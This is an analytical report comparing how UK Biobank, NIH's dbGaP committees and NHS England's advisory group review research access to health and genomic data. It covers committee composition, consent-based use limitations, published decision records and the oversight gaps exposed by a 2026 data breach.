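The rules for NHS England's group count the members whom the data holder doesn't employ, but the same count would be misleading for UK Biobank. Its trustees need not be employees, but they are responsible for the direction and control of the whole charity, so they have a stake in its reputation and success whether or not it pays them a salary.

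The terms do not reserve a place for a participant or other lay member. By contrast, Our Future Health, another large British health study, describes in *The Access Board* a board of experts, members of the public and participants that approves research on its data and samples.

The committee's work has also narrowed. In 2011 it was supposed to confirm the recommendation on every application. It now sets policy and decides on contentious research, requests to contact participants again, and the use of blood and other samples, which run out. It meets quarterly, so under the old rule it would have to confirm almost 350 new projects at each meeting at the 2025 rate.

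### Advice on ethics

The Access Committee gets ethical advice from Ethox, a bioethics centre at the University of Oxford. According to the 2026 annex, Ethox reviews applications, and its director, Michael Parker, attends the committee's meetings. The 2022 procedures describe a looser arrangement, in which Ethox gives advice on request and regularly discusses applications under review, so it is unclear whether Ethox reads the hundreds of applications that staff consider routine.

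The committee can also refer an application to the Ethics Advisory Committee or the Participant Advisory Group. The Participant Advisory Group can comment on the applications it receives but cannot vote on them.

The Ethics Advisory Committee mainly advises on policy. Under its terms of reference (UK Biobank, 2025), it considers individual applications only if the Access Committee asks for help or the ethics committee itself sees "a clear and important ethical or legal issue". Its members can't see an issue in an application they haven't been told about. Under the 2022 procedures, a representative of the ethics committee attends the Access Committee's meetings, which helps keep them informed.

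### The end of the Ethics and Governance Council

UK Biobank used to have a more independent watchdog. Its main funders, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, set up the Ethics and Governance Council in November 2004 to check that the project kept its promises to participants. A government white paper had suggested letting the Council veto uses of the data, but it never got that power. It could complain to the board or the funders and, if that failed, criticise UK Biobank in public.

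Laurie and colleagues, who were the Council's chair, secretary and vice-chair, describe one case. UK Biobank had promised to destroy all the health information of anyone who withdrew completely. In 2007 it realised that its backup system made this impossible and asked the Council what to do. The Council questioned the system's designer and decided that what mattered was that no researcher would use the data again. UK Biobank then rewrote its participant leaflet, and both bodies published the change. As insiders, the three had reason to choose a flattering case, but it does show that the Council obtained technical details and a public correction.

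The UK Biobank Ethics and Governance Council could also follow every application for access. Its *Annual Review 2016/17* reported that most requests for data were to test a specific hypothesis and were uncontroversial. The Council had examined a very small number in detail and advised the Access Committee on them.

In 2018 the Ethics Advisory Committee replaced the Council. According to UK Biobank's *Ethics*, the Council itself suggested the change, recommending closer integration because the project had developed so quickly. The funders and the board agreed.

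| | Ethics and Governance Council, 2004–2018 | Ethics Advisory Committee, terms of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Open competition, with the funders' approval | UK Biobank's board |
| Chair | From outside UK Biobank | A member of UK Biobank's board |
| Seats for participants | None reserved | Up to two |
| Access applications | Could follow all of them | Only by referral or for an important issue |
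| Minutes | On the Council's public website | Go to the board |
| Public meetings | At least one a year | None required |
| Public criticism | Could issue a statement | No such power in its terms |

The new committee has some advantages. Participants can now have seats by right, whereas some Council members just happened to have joined the study. If the board fills every place, outsiders and participants will outnumber board members six to three. All members must be independent of day-to-day management, and the funders may send observers.

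Still, the Council's job of monitoring UK Biobank and reporting publicly on it disappeared. The new committee's founding terms, from UK Biobank (2018), made the board responsible for governance and left the funders to ensure that the board was properly accountable. Those terms required the board to consult the funders before appointing members, but the 2025 terms don't mention this. A committee that is chosen by the board and reports to it can give frank advice in private, but the public may never find out if the board ignores that advice.

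### The case for letting the charity decide

UK Biobank supports more research than most committees could review case by case. By its own count, more than 22,000 researchers in over 60 countries have worked on around 5,000 projects and published 18,000 papers. Approval generally takes weeks. If a panel of outsiders had to read every application, many of which would raise no difficult question, researchers would probably wait longer.

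The charity also has less reason to favour itself than the geneticists had when they controlled access to their own data. Its founders created it to run a resource for others, and it doesn't normally compete with applicants to publish results. But some of its senior people have research interests. In the annual report, the deputy chief scientist mentions having a research team that was waiting to use UK Biobank's new sleep data.

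A single process makes equal treatment easier. Applicants face the same test and sign the same contract, and students and researchers from poorer countries can pay less. The main exception is that researchers who fund new measurements can have exclusive use of the results for nine months. Some volunteers dislike the openness. 166 withdrew after press reports about researchers in China using the data, and 31 withdrew after reports about insurers. These are few out of 500,000, but they suggest that treating all applicants alike won't satisfy everyone who gave consent.

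The trustees' accountability may be the best reason for leaving decisions with the charity. They answer to the charity regulator. As Cheah and Piasecki pointed out, it is harder to say whom an independent committee answers to. If an outside panel approved a reckless project, the trustees would still have to deal with the consequences.

But trustees depend on staff to tell them what they need to know. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, asks in its *Consolidated Biobank questions* (2026) how earlier assurances to the board could have been true, given what UK Biobank admitted in 2026 about losing control of its data. Its *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) complains that practice undermines the safeguards UK Biobank promises, and that little has changed in more than three years. medConfidential is a determined opponent, and these are accusations rather than findings.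 UK Biobank's own investigation lends some support to the point about the board, because it found that managers had been too slow to report the sale listings to trustees.

That investigation also shows how hard it is for a charity to examine itself. All five members of the Oversight Committee already served on UK Biobank committees. They included Ferguson, who chaired the Access Committee responsible for the access rules, and the chair of the Ethics Advisory Committee. The secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, whom the committee also interviewed as an executive. The committee did hire an independent risk expert, and its report is critical of the charity. But an outside body could have examined, without Ferguson taking part, whether the Access Committee had done its job.

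The arguments from scale and speed justify leaving routine applications to staff. They don't justify letting the board choose everyone who hears the difficult cases, or having nobody outside monitor the process and report publicly. From 2012 to 2018, UK Biobank had a staff-led process and an independent Council, which examined so few applications closely that it can hardly have caused much delay. The Council might not have prevented the 2026 breach, since researchers were already downloading data while it existed, but it could have questioned that practice in public.

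UK Biobank has stopped taking applications for new projects and aims to start again in late 2026. The Oversight Committee has ordered an end-to-end review of the access procedures, including who oversees applications and whether there should be tougher penalties for researchers. The committee did not specify how much outside help the review should have, asking only for "such external assistance as may be required".

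## The governing rules of the NIH committees for dbGaP

The NIH committees apply a narrower test than UK Biobank's. The test varies by dataset because dbGaP is a collection of separate studies, each with its own consent forms. NIH launched dbGaP in response to its policy on genome-wide association studies, which scan many people's DNA for variants linked to a disease or trait. According to NCBI (2013), dbGaP holds genetic and health data on individuals, medical images and analysis results, along with research protocols and questionnaires that put them in context.

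Anyone can read about a study before requesting its data, but access to individual participants' records requires a committee's approval. NCBI's *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026) describes public pages that summarise each study and a search tool that filters studies by disease or consent group (participants who agreed to the same uses of their data).

### From researcher to committee

Once the applicant's signing official has approved a request, dbGaP forwards it to the committee in charge of each dataset. Many of NIH's more than two dozen institutes and centers have their own committee. According to NIH's *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)*, institutes with similar interests can also share one, as those for addiction, aging and mental health do. A few committees handle the data from a single large project, such as The Cancer Genome Atlas.

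A researcher who wants to compare a heart study with a cancer study may therefore need two approvals. If one committee refuses, the other's approval may be of little use.

NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026), part of a request for federal clearance of its online forms, describes a new application system intended to cut paperwork. Collaborators at other universities can sign the main application instead of filing identical ones, and researchers whose project hasn't changed can use a simpler renewal.

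### Who sits on a committee

NIH's 2008 *Charge to the Data Access Committees*, the committees' founding document, reserves membership for "senior Federal employees with appropriate scientific, bioethics, and human subjects research expertise". The institute that convenes a committee can set the members' terms. Outside consultants may attend a meeting or advise in writing, but they can't vote.

The committee at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) is typical of those formed under these rules. NIAID's *Data Access Committee* lists ten people, none of them lay members. The chair is the acting director of the institute's data science office, and the co-chair is a data scientist there. Four of the other eight come from divisions that fund outside research on AIDS, other infections, and allergy and immunology. Three work in the institute's own research division or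 its vaccine research center. The roster shows where in the institute each member works, but not who provides the expertise in ethics.

Under standards issued in September 2025, a repository counts as an NIH controlled-access repository only if federal employees review the access requests, either directly or through a partner system (NIH, 2025). Each of these repositories must use NIH committees and register the committees' charters and rosters with NIH. The registration is internal, so the rule doesn't require institutes to publish their rosters, though NIAID does.

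### One request that fits and one that does not

The charge requires every proposed use to be "consistent with the data use limitations" set by the institution that submitted the data. Suppose 3,000 people joined a study of type 2 diabetes, and their consent form allowed only diabetes research. The university that ran the study submits the data to dbGaP with that limitation.

One team asks for the data to find genetic variants that predict which people with diabetes will develop kidney damage. This is diabetes research, so the committee can approve it if the rest of the application is in order. Another team wants to search the same genomes for variants linked to depression. The committee should refuse because the participants did not agree to research on depression, even though the team's methods are sound and depression affects many people.

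The second team can revise and resubmit its request, but arguing that the work is important won't help. It could redesign the project to study whether depression makes diabetes worse, which would probably fit, or look for a consent group that allowed broader research.

Some requests are harder to classify. Obesity is a major cause of type 2 diabetes, so a committee might have to decide whether a study of obesity is closely enough connected to count as diabetes research, and two committees could reasonably disagree. But most of the work is comparing two short pieces of text, so the clear cases are well suited to software.

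UK Biobank could have approved both teams, since both are doing health research that is plausibly in the public interest. The NIH test is narrower because the reviewers don't have to decide which research is worth doing. They therefore have less room to favour a fashionable subject or a well-known applicant, and they keep the promise made to the participants. But a committee applying this test may approve a trivial study and refuse one that would have helped many patients.

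The Data Use Certification, NIH's data use agreement, also gives the committees wide scope to consider harm. Since January 2025, NIH has reserved the right to reject a request or stop a project if it has significant potential to harm participants, their families, the groups they belong to or national security, "or for any reason at NIH's discretion". The same section of the previous agreement had no such clause.

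So a committee can weigh harm against a request that fits the limitations, but it can't approve a request that falls outside them, however beneficial the research. Because of the discretionary clause, the charge also no longer covers all the grounds for refusal. An applicant whose project fits the limitations can expect approval but has no right to it. NIH's guide for applicants describes how to resubmit a rejected request but doesn't mention an appeal.

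### Who writes the limitations

A committee can apply such a simple test because the university does the difficult part before it submits the data, when it certifies which uses are appropriate and which ones the consent forms exclude. An ethics board or similar body at the university reviews this certification. NIH staff then enter the limitations into dbGaP, and the committees take them as given.

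The scientists who produced the data therefore have no vote on requests, but their institution writes the rule that the committee applies. Some limitations restrict more than the research topic. dbGaP's description of its collection for general research use gives examples of restrictions on other data, including a requirement to collaborate and a ban on use by commercial companies. If applicants must collaborate with the original team, that team can keep out a rival by declining to work with them. Such a condition may well reflect a promise to participants, but it also suits scientists who would rather not share their data.

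The contract also lets the original scientists and their collaborators, unlike other users, do research beyond what their access request describes, as long as they have any required ethics approval and meet the study's other terms.

Central review removes only part of the conflict of interest that Shabani and colleagues found in committees run by data producers. A geneticist's university can still attach unnecessarily strict limitations at the start, and the charge gives the NIH committees no power to loosen them.

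### The central committee for general research use

Some participants agreed to let their data be used for any kind of research. Requests for these data have almost no limitations to meet, so separate reviews by several institutes achieve little. NIH therefore created a central committee for these datasets, and a single application covers all of them.

NIH's *Charge to the Central Data Access Committee* requires members to come from the existing committees and to represent at least seven institutes or centers. Members serve renewable one-year terms, and four make a quorum. The roster attached to the charge names seven people, but two are from the National Cancer Institute, so it covers only six institutes. NIH policy staff distribute the requests, manage the voting system, correspond with applicants and keep the records.

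The central committee had to check that a request was consistent with NIH policy and any limitations that applied. It was not instructed to make up for the broad consent by asking whether the research was worthwhile. People who gave the broadest permission therefore got the least demanding review of how researchers used their data. That is a fair reading of their consent, though some may have assumed that somebody would still judge the projects.

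### Independent of the scientists, employed by the funder

The NIH committees are independent of the scientists who produced the data, but not of NIH, which funds much of the research, runs the database, employs the reviewers and provides their administrative support.

NIH has reasons both to share data and to restrict access to it. It funds studies partly so that others can reuse the results, and that money would be poorly spent if nobody could get into the database. But NIH would also take much of the blame for a serious leak. A funder is less likely than a rival laboratory to withhold data out of self-interest, and in that respect the NIH arrangement is a clear improvement on committees of data producers.

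The committees are less independent when the applicant is from NIH. The agency's own scientists also apply for dbGaP data, after getting permission from their institute, and the committees review requests from NIH staff who want data in order to oversee a programme. A member of the NIAID committee could therefore judge a request from a close colleague. The 2008 charge has no rule about this. NIH's newer standard documents for committees may have one, but repositories have to request them from NIH's policy office. The narrow test gives some protection, because it is harder to stretch "diabetes only" to favour a colleague than to stretch "public interest".

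NIH also had to keep its committees consistent with one another. NIH's *Charge to the Participant Protection and Data Management Steering Committee* gave this job to the committees' chairs and staff from NIH offices that deal with ethics and human research, who were to meet at least every two months. This arrangement does not seem to have been enough. *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that in 2021 an internal working group found that NIH's committees and repository overseers had little contact with each other and no common approach to risk. The findings covered all of NIH's controlled-access repositories, so dbGaP may have been better than average.

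### Where the public sat

The original design included members of the public, but well above the committees that handled access requests. NIH's *GWAS Oversight Structure*, a chart from 2007, places "public representatives" and senior experts on the Advisory Committee to the Director, which had a role in overseeing policy. Institute directors formed a separate senior oversight committee. Steering committees of NIH staff sat below these two bodies, and the access committees sat below the steering committees. The chart labels the chairs of the access committees as federal employees.

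The public representatives could therefore comment on the rules but had no part in applying them. The steering committee's minutes went only to its own members and the chairs of the senior oversight committee, so outsiders would have learned little from them about how the access committees behaved.

The ordinary dbGaP committees still have no public representatives, and the 2025 standards leave no room for them.

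One collection in dbGaP, the HeLa genome data, works differently. HeLa cells, used in laboratories worldwide, descend from a tumour that killed Henrietta Lacks, an African American woman, in 1951. Doctors had taken the cells without her knowledge. Scientists broke no law when they sequenced the HeLa genome, but the sequence also revealed information about her living relatives. In 2013, after months of negotiation with the family, NIH put the whole-genome data under controlled access.

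A special working group reviews requests for the HeLa genome data. BioPharm International reported that two of its original six members represented the Lacks family and the others came from medicine, science and bioethics. Its first chair was a retired head of paediatrics at Howard University (NIH, 2013). Applicants must do biomedical research, disclose any commercial plans, acknowledge Lacks in their publications and not contact the family. The group received its first six requests in 2013. It recommended approving four and asked for more information on the other two, with intellectual property a prominent concern, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *NIH Approves First Uses of HeLa Genome* (2013). The group was still reporting on requests in December 2024, when its co-chairs presented *HeLa Genome Data Access Working Group Report Findings to the ACD* (Graham and Jorgenson,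 2024).

Unlike the ordinary committees, the HeLa group includes outsiders, but it lacks their authority to decide requests. Under NIH's *HeLa Genome Data Use Agreement*, it reports its findings to the Advisory Committee to the Director, which makes a recommendation to the Director, who decides. Handling thousands of requests this way would be slow.

The Lacks family is also unusual because its members are publicly known and could negotiate with the head of NIH, which thousands of anonymous volunteers can't do. But Our Future Health has participants on the board that approves its research, so anonymity doesn't fully explain leaving participants out.

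### What the researcher signs

Under the Data Use Certification, researchers may not try to identify participants or generate information that would make them easy to identify, such as a facial image. They may not sell the data, and they need NIH's written approval to share it with anyone outside the approved request. A researcher who moves to another university must close the project first and apply again through the new employer.

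An institution that discovers a leak or a breach of the terms must tell NIH within 24 hours and send a detailed written report within three business days. NIH can investigate, and it can suspend access to all the controlled genomic data under its policy, not just the dataset in question. This gives a large university a strong incentive to comply, but also a reason not to report a minor breach.

The rule on destroying data has an exception. After a project closes, the institution may keep encrypted copies of the minimum data it needs to support its published results or meet other record-keeping rules. It can use these copies only to check those results, and must keep protecting them. Other scientists have good reason to want verifiable findings, but the exception means some data will remain on university computers for years after a committee's approval has ended.

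NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) also prohibits researchers from sharing generative AI models trained on controlled genomic data, or the models' parameters (weights). Such a model can memorise parts of its training data, so sharing its weights might pass on somebody's genomic data.

### The proposed policy

In December 2025, NIH (2025) published a draft Controlled-Access Data Policy for all the human research it supports. It gave mainly security reasons. A Justice Department rule restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", and Congress had told NIH to consider national security when sharing genomic data. NIH had already barred institutions in those countries from its controlled repositories in April 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies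 for Congress, had also recommended that NIH monitor researchers' compliance more actively.

The draft would require controls on eleven kinds of data, including genomes, protein measurements, health records, precise locations and scans of the face or head. Researchers could share these openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or international agreement allowed it.

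This would probably create a lot more work for access committees, but the draft specifies little about who should do it. A repository outside NIH's own system would have to review requests in advance, confirm applicants' identities, restrict sharing with countries of concern and meet a security standard. Asking users to register would not be enough. But the reviewers would not have to be federal employees, and no rule would bar the scientists who produced the data from reviewing requests. The minimum standards also do not require monitoring users after approval, although the auditors recommended it.

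NIH proposed changing its Genomic Data Sharing Policy at the same time. The revised policy would cover only human data, and its full requirements would apply to studies with at least 100 participants. Institutes could no longer extend its scope. Researchers would generally have six months to make new data available and could not share data from samples collected after 2015 without the participants' consent.

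One of the smaller changes could matter a good deal to the access committees. It would let universities have a suitably qualified individual or office review the certification of data use limitations, instead of an ethics board or its equivalent. This would save time, and an office that does the job every week might do it better. But the access committees don't reconsider the limitations, so if one person misreads a consent form, every later reviewer could apply the mistake.

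NIH also asked about wider use of imputation servers, which fill gaps in a researcher's genetic data by comparing them with a large reference set. Researchers upload their data and receive the completed version without getting a copy of the reference set. NIH currently allows this only in limited cases, such as a server run for its National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Under the proposal, approved users could run such servers if they protected them against attacks and a federal agency funded or operated them.

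The comment period closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH released the responses the following month as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). The University of California supported the aims but wanted substantial clarification and more consultation before NIH settled the policy. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, still lists both proposals as under consideration.

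## What the published decision records show

NHS England publishes its advisory group's minutes, so an outsider can often follow an application from one meeting to the next. UK Biobank and NIH mainly publish information about approved projects. The table compares what an outsider can learn about a single request. A dash means the organisation does not appear to publish that item for individual requests.

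| | NHS England's advisory group | UK Biobank | NIH committees for dbGaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Names and roles, with absences for particular items | – | – |
| Interests declared | Yes | – | – |
| Reasons | Comments on each application | – | – |
| Conditions | Those the group asked for | Standard contract only | Standard contract and the dataset's limitations |
| Dissent | Sometimes, usually without a name | – | – |
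| Final decision | Approvals, in a separate register | Approvals, as project summaries | Approvals, with research statements |
| Later use | Audits of some recipients | Researchers' publications | Researchers' publications and a table of incidents |

### Two heart studies

The Arterial Revascularisation Trial compared two types of heart bypass surgery. In December 2017, on the trial's tenth anniversary, the University of Oxford asked NHS Digital for one last report on about 1,837 identifiable patients to compare survival after ten years. It also wanted to keep the data for five more years to answer questions about its publications.

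Five members considered the request, according to IGARD's *Minutes of meeting held 14th December 2017* (2017). They welcomed the study but had expected to read more about how it would improve patients' care. They looked at the consent materials and acknowledged that the researchers had worked hard to keep their information for participants up to date. They recommended approval on the one condition that this information be easy to find on the study's website and include the wording of the latest newsletter. The chair would check this after the meeting. The entry does not record whether the website changed.

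Another Oxford study, the Heart Vessels and Fat cohort, had more trouble. It first came up for review in 2017, returned in 2019 and 2020, and reached AGD in August 2024. AGD advised that the researchers should keep the data they had but not work on them further until they had resolved some questions about consent. When the study came back for renewal on 10 July 2025, NHS England asked the group to make sure the consent covered all the years of data requested.

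According to NHS England's minutes for that day, the applicant had tried to address every earlier point, but it was still unclear when participants thought the study would end. The earliest consent forms also mentioned only "medical records", which might not cover data requested from NHS England.

The group deferred the application and suggested that NHS England's staff go through each version of the consent form and note how many people had signed it. It also suggested that the researchers ask a few of those who signed the early forms what they had understood "medical records" and the end of the study to mean. The researchers would then set an end date and tell the participants.

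Asking the participants seems a better way to interpret an old form than having officials argue over the phrase. But the study had been coming back for eight years, and the early forms had existed all that time. Mistakes in the minutes also make the study's history harder to trace. The minutes attribute the 2017 meetings to DAAG, which had closed that January, and date one of them to 2027.

### What changes between meetings

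At the December 2017 meeting, IGARD also considered a University College London application to link children's health and education records, which it had declined to recommend in September. The application now came with a briefing note, evidence that the Department for Education had agreed to the use, and several corrections. IGARD deferred it again because it wanted a clearer legal basis for passing identifying details from the department to NHS Digital. It also wanted the department to update its own privacy notice, which the university could not do on the department's behalf.

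A Newcastle project that planned to use machine learning to study people who have several long-term conditions and take many medicines ran into a similar problem in 2026. NHS England's minutes for 26 March record that the group did not support the application "at this time", largely because it could not tell which organisations were responsible for the data. One of the organisations involved was an NHS England unit that was about to close. The team had applied in November 2025, and its funding ran out five days after the meeting. The group suggested that NHS England make sure the funding end date would not cause any issues.

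A Leeds hospital trust had an easier time with its study of heart valve patients, which returned in July 2025, five weeks after its first review, with the changes marked in the text. The group supported it but repeated two requests for clearer wording from the first review. Members noted that both AGD and IGARD had asked for marked-up versions before, because they made it much quicker to see what had changed.

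The minutes sometimes reveal problems that a list of approved projects would not. In May 2025, it emerged that researchers at Moorfields Eye Hospital, who were looking for signs of dementia in the retina, hadn't known that NHS England had been filtering the data it sent them. They worried that this might have biased their results. The group supported sending the extra data if the researchers needed them, and wanted to know whether any earlier research had to be redone.

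The group supported most of the applications it saw at the two 2025 meetings discussed here. On 1 May it supported all seven outside applications, two of them only if the applicant or NHS England dealt with substantial comments. On 10 July it supported four of six, three of them on similar conditions. It deferred the Oxford cohort's application and gave early advice on the sixth, a company's proposal to use a large language model to find patients for clinical trials.

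This count would be hard to extend over several years because the wording of the outcomes keeps changing. IGARD recommended approval, with or without conditions, or deferred. AGD was "supportive" or, by March 2026, "not supportive". NHS England's minutes for 23 April 2026 use new wording for three applications, recording that the group had found "significant concerns" within the points on which NHS England wanted advice.

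For one of the three, an eye study from Cambridge, the group's standard wording doesn't match its detailed comments. NHS England had asked about consent and about people who withdraw. The group found no significant issues with consent and wanted only clearer paperwork on withdrawal. Its significant concern was the information the study gave to participants. A researcher who counted "significant concerns" as refusals would probably misjudge the group's view of the two original questions.

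### Lay members and dissent

The minutes don't attribute any point about either heart study to a lay member. The 2017 minutes list members without their roles. AGD's minutes give roles, and a lay adviser, Miranda Winram, attended in July 2025. The whole group is recorded as suggesting that participants be asked what they thought they had agreed to, although this is the sort of suggestion a lay member might make.

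The contributions of NHS England's own staff are easier to trace than those of outside members, because the minutes often identify staff by the office they represent. An outside member who speaks alone is usually recorded as "an AGD independent member". On 1 May 2025, for example, the group discussed criteria under which staff could approve the addition of new datasets without bringing every case back to the group. According to NHS England's minutes, one independent member also wanted to require the study to consult patients and the public and show that they supported adding the data. Two of the five independent members present were lay advisers. The minutes don't identify who made the suggestion or record whether the others disagreed with it.

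Members may speak more freely if the minutes don't name them, but outsiders then can't judge whether the lay members make much difference. Members who aren't lay also ask for public involvement. On 23 April 2026, for example, no lay adviser attended when the group discussed NHS Resolution's plan to compare maternity data with its claims records, but the group still strongly advised NHS Resolution to consult the public before processing any data.

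### Declared interests

AGD's minutes, published by NHS England, record members' interests and what the group decided about them. In February 2025, Paul Affleck, the ethics specialist, left the discussion of an application tied to his university, and the group judged that a personal link the chair had declared was not a conflict. In June, a lay member who had done paid work on training for Our Future Health declared it and then took part in a discussion. Later that month, a member with a professional link to an applicant left for that item.

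On 26 March 2026 members made seven declarations of interest, and nobody had to leave. Jo Knight, a research specialist, had professional links to the University of Manchester, which had submitted one application, and to two contributors to the Newcastle application. The group supported neither application.

One of that day's applications came from NHS England. Every member declared a professional link to NHS England and confirmed having no extra knowledge of the application, and the group agreed that this was not a conflict of interest. Three of the members attended as NHS England staff. It is hard to see why a member should leave for an application tied to his university when staff can stay for one from their employer. A practical reason may be that the group needs at least two NHS England members for a quorum.

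The minutes give the outcome of each declaration of interest but rarely the reasoning. In May 2025 the group was still finalising a written procedure on interests, which it planned to publish. Outsiders would need it to judge whether the group treats its members consistently.

### GP records for UK Biobank

In July 2025, AGD also advised on safeguards at UK Biobank. NHS England had collected GP records for COVID-19 purposes, and the government was preparing to let it share them, with participants' consent, for other health research. UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England were to be the first three recipients.

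NHS England asked whether the group supported the plan, whether anything had to happen first, and whether it could sign the agreements without consulting the group again. The group considered the existing agreements "sufficiently robust" and saw no need for safeguards beyond those in a regular agreement. It questioned whether NHS England needed all the special conditions it had drafted, one of which required the studies to obey a law that already applied to them. But it wanted NHS England to explain the initiative to the public, and it suggested considering a condition on how long studies could keep data, especially where a parent had consented for a child. The minutes record no direct answer to the last question.

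According to the same minutes, the members had not seen the three agreements. They had some basis for their opinion, because they had the proposed new wording and reviewed similar agreements every week. But their recorded advice is about contracts, consent and public information, and doesn't mention whether researchers could export files from UK Biobank's platform, which is how data reached the sellers in 2026.

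NHS England had examined UK Biobank's paperwork more closely that March, when it audited a random sample of 25 approved recipients, chosen to include some who had downloaded NHS data to their own systems. For each one, UK Biobank supplied the application, the contract, evidence of the approval process and, where available, the latest annual report. The auditors found that all 25 had gone through the proper process and that their purposes fitted UK Biobank's agreement with NHS England. Six had not completed their latest annual report, but the auditors accepted the explanations.

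The auditors rated the overall risk as low but found two departures from the contract. UK Biobank's documents did not mention the duty to tell NHS England immediately about a security incident, and UK Biobank did not make researchers explain how and where they had destroyed their data. Checking 25 files is a reasonable way to test whether an organisation follows its own approval process, but it shows little about what researchers do with the data afterwards, since the files consist largely of the researchers' own descriptions.

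The government issued the legal directions in February 2026. Gray (2026), in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, told NHS England's board that AGD had reviewed the three studies' consents and found them appropriate. A separate group, including the National Data Guardian and representatives of doctors' organisations, was also satisfied. The studies still had to meet other criteria before they received any GP data, and could let outside researchers use it only in a secure environment. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* adds that researchers would have to wait until the Department of Health and Social Care approved the security of UK Biobank's platform.

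So AGD's favourable advice was only one of several checks on the GP data. After the sale listings, another advisory group focused on the technical gap. NHS England's *Data Strategy Advisory Panel minutes May 2026* (2026) record that members wanted a consistent, enforceable definition of a secure environment, with output checking as a core requirement.

### What UK Biobank keeps to itself

The audit shows that UK Biobank has a file on the approval of each project, but little of this is public. UK Biobank publishes summaries of approved projects, but it does not appear to publish the Access Committee's minutes, the applications it refuses or its reasons.

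An outsider can therefore find out that a project exists and what it is for, but not whether it went to the committee, whether anyone objected, or how the applicant had to change it. UK Biobank does not let staff refuse an application on their own, but without a record of refusals, outsiders cannot tell how well that rule works.

UK Biobank has some good reasons to be discreet about refusals. A rejected proposal may contain an idea the applicant hopes to pursue elsewhere, and a published refusal could embarrass someone who merely misunderstood the rules. But UK Biobank could publish the number of refusals each year and the general grounds for them without identifying anyone.

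### Thousands of approvals at dbGaP

NIH publishes little about how its committees discuss requests, but it and its staff have published more figures. The best early account covers the committee for the Genetic Association Information Network (GAIN), a set of six genetic studies. The committee started work in June 2007. *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* (Ramos, Din-Lovinescu and colleagues, 2013) reports that the committee received 945 requests through 2011 and approved 749 (79%). The median time from receipt to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011.

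Just over half of the proposed projects were about conditions the GAIN studies had covered, such as psoriasis and diabetes. Another 26% aimed to develop research methods, and 17% would use the GAIN participants as extra controls in other studies. Almost half of the projects therefore went beyond the original conditions, which is a good argument for sharing data beyond specialists in the same disease.

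The other 196 requests may include some that applicants withdrew or were still revising when the count ended, so they were not necessarily all refused. GAIN was also a single committee in dbGaP's early years, so its approval rate may not be typical of the committees today.

Use of the database grew quickly. Paltoo, Rodriguez and colleagues (2014) reported in *Data use under the NIH GWAS Data Sharing Policy and future directions* that it had served 2,221 investigators. By January 2017, the committees had approved about 28,000 requests from more than 4,500 investigators in 46 countries (NIH, 2017). That is about six requests per investigator, partly because a project that combines several datasets can need several approvals. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* lists 42,292 approved requests by July 2018, about 50% more than 18 months earlier. These totals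 exclude refusals, so they can't show whether the committees became stricter or more lenient.

The figures on violations are hard to compare. NIH had found 38 by July 2018, about 0.1% of approved requests. Ramos and colleagues counted eight incidents at GAIN alone, about 1% of its approvals. Most were procedural, and none breached a participant's confidentiality. GAIN's users may have been more careless than later ones, its small committee may have noticed more of what they did, or the two counts may have used different definitions of a violation.

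Evidence on review times since GAIN is mostly anecdotal. In 2017 NIH acknowledged that many users had expressed frustration with the system and asked for comments. One experienced user, a doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital, replied that several committees took one to three working days but that the process was "absolutely abysmal" at others, such as the cancer institute's, which took about two months (NIH, *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management*). A 2025 cancer research paper, *Clonal cell states link gastroesophageal junction tissues with metaplasia and cancer*, tells readers who want its data that NIH typically takes two to four weeks. Neither is an official statistic, but both suggest that the wait depends a good deal on the dataset.

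NCBI's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data* explains that each study's public page gives the committee's email address, the contract, the consent group and the restrictions on use. dbGaP also posts the research statements of approved users. A reader can compare a statement with the restrictions to see whether the project seems to fit, which is most of what the committee does. Readers can't check rejected requests this way because dbGaP doesn't post them.

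### The case for a public log

In *dbGaP data access requests* (2011), Walker, Starks and colleagues called for greater transparency about requests to the database. NIH later added a "Facts & Figures" section to its website, and its genome research institute, NHGRI, described the addition as an effort to promote transparency. Shabani, Dyke and colleagues proposed a public log that would go further by including declined requests and security incidents.

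Each of the three arrangements already publishes part of such a log. NHS England publishes a register of approved uses and the group's comments on many applications, including some it did not support. UK Biobank publishes summaries of approved projects. NIH publishes approved research statements and, at least for the period up to 2018, a table of incidents (NIH, 2018) that briefly describes each one, the rule that applied and NIH's response. In one incident, an investigator supplying data, rather than someone using it, put participants at risk by submitting a dataset with identifier codes that were not random enough.

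The most important gap in the published records is the absence of declined requests. Suppose a committee approves one study of obesity as diabetes research and refuses another. If it published both statements with a sentence of explanation, outsiders could see whether the projects really differed or the committee had favoured somebody, and future applicants could learn which obesity studies qualify. If it published only the approved statement, applicants might well conclude that any study of obesity would pass.

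Keeping a log takes staff time, which small committees may not have. For most of the 212 committees in the European Genome-phenome Archive, Shabani and colleagues could not tell whether the committee lacked proper procedures or had not described them. Committees for large institutions and consortia generally published more, probably because small studies lacked money and motivation. It is therefore more realistic to ask NIH or UK Biobank for a detailed log than to ask a laboratory with one dataset.

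### What happens outside the minutes

Even NHS England's minutes cover only what happens in front of the group. The minutes give each application a reference number, and the Data Uses Register includes details of the applications NHS England approves. A reader can match the two records, but approval doesn't show that NHS England accepted the group's comments.

An applicant can leave one of the group's comments unanswered and still get support. In one application, University of Birmingham researchers wanted long-term results from a trial of treatments for an irregular heartbeat. In February 2025 the group asked the researchers to be more open with participants about why the study needed to use NHS numbers. When the application returned on 1 May, the papers did not address this, and nobody had explained whether the applicant had considered it. The group supported the application anyway and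 suggested consulting patients on the point, which was sensible if the point was minor.

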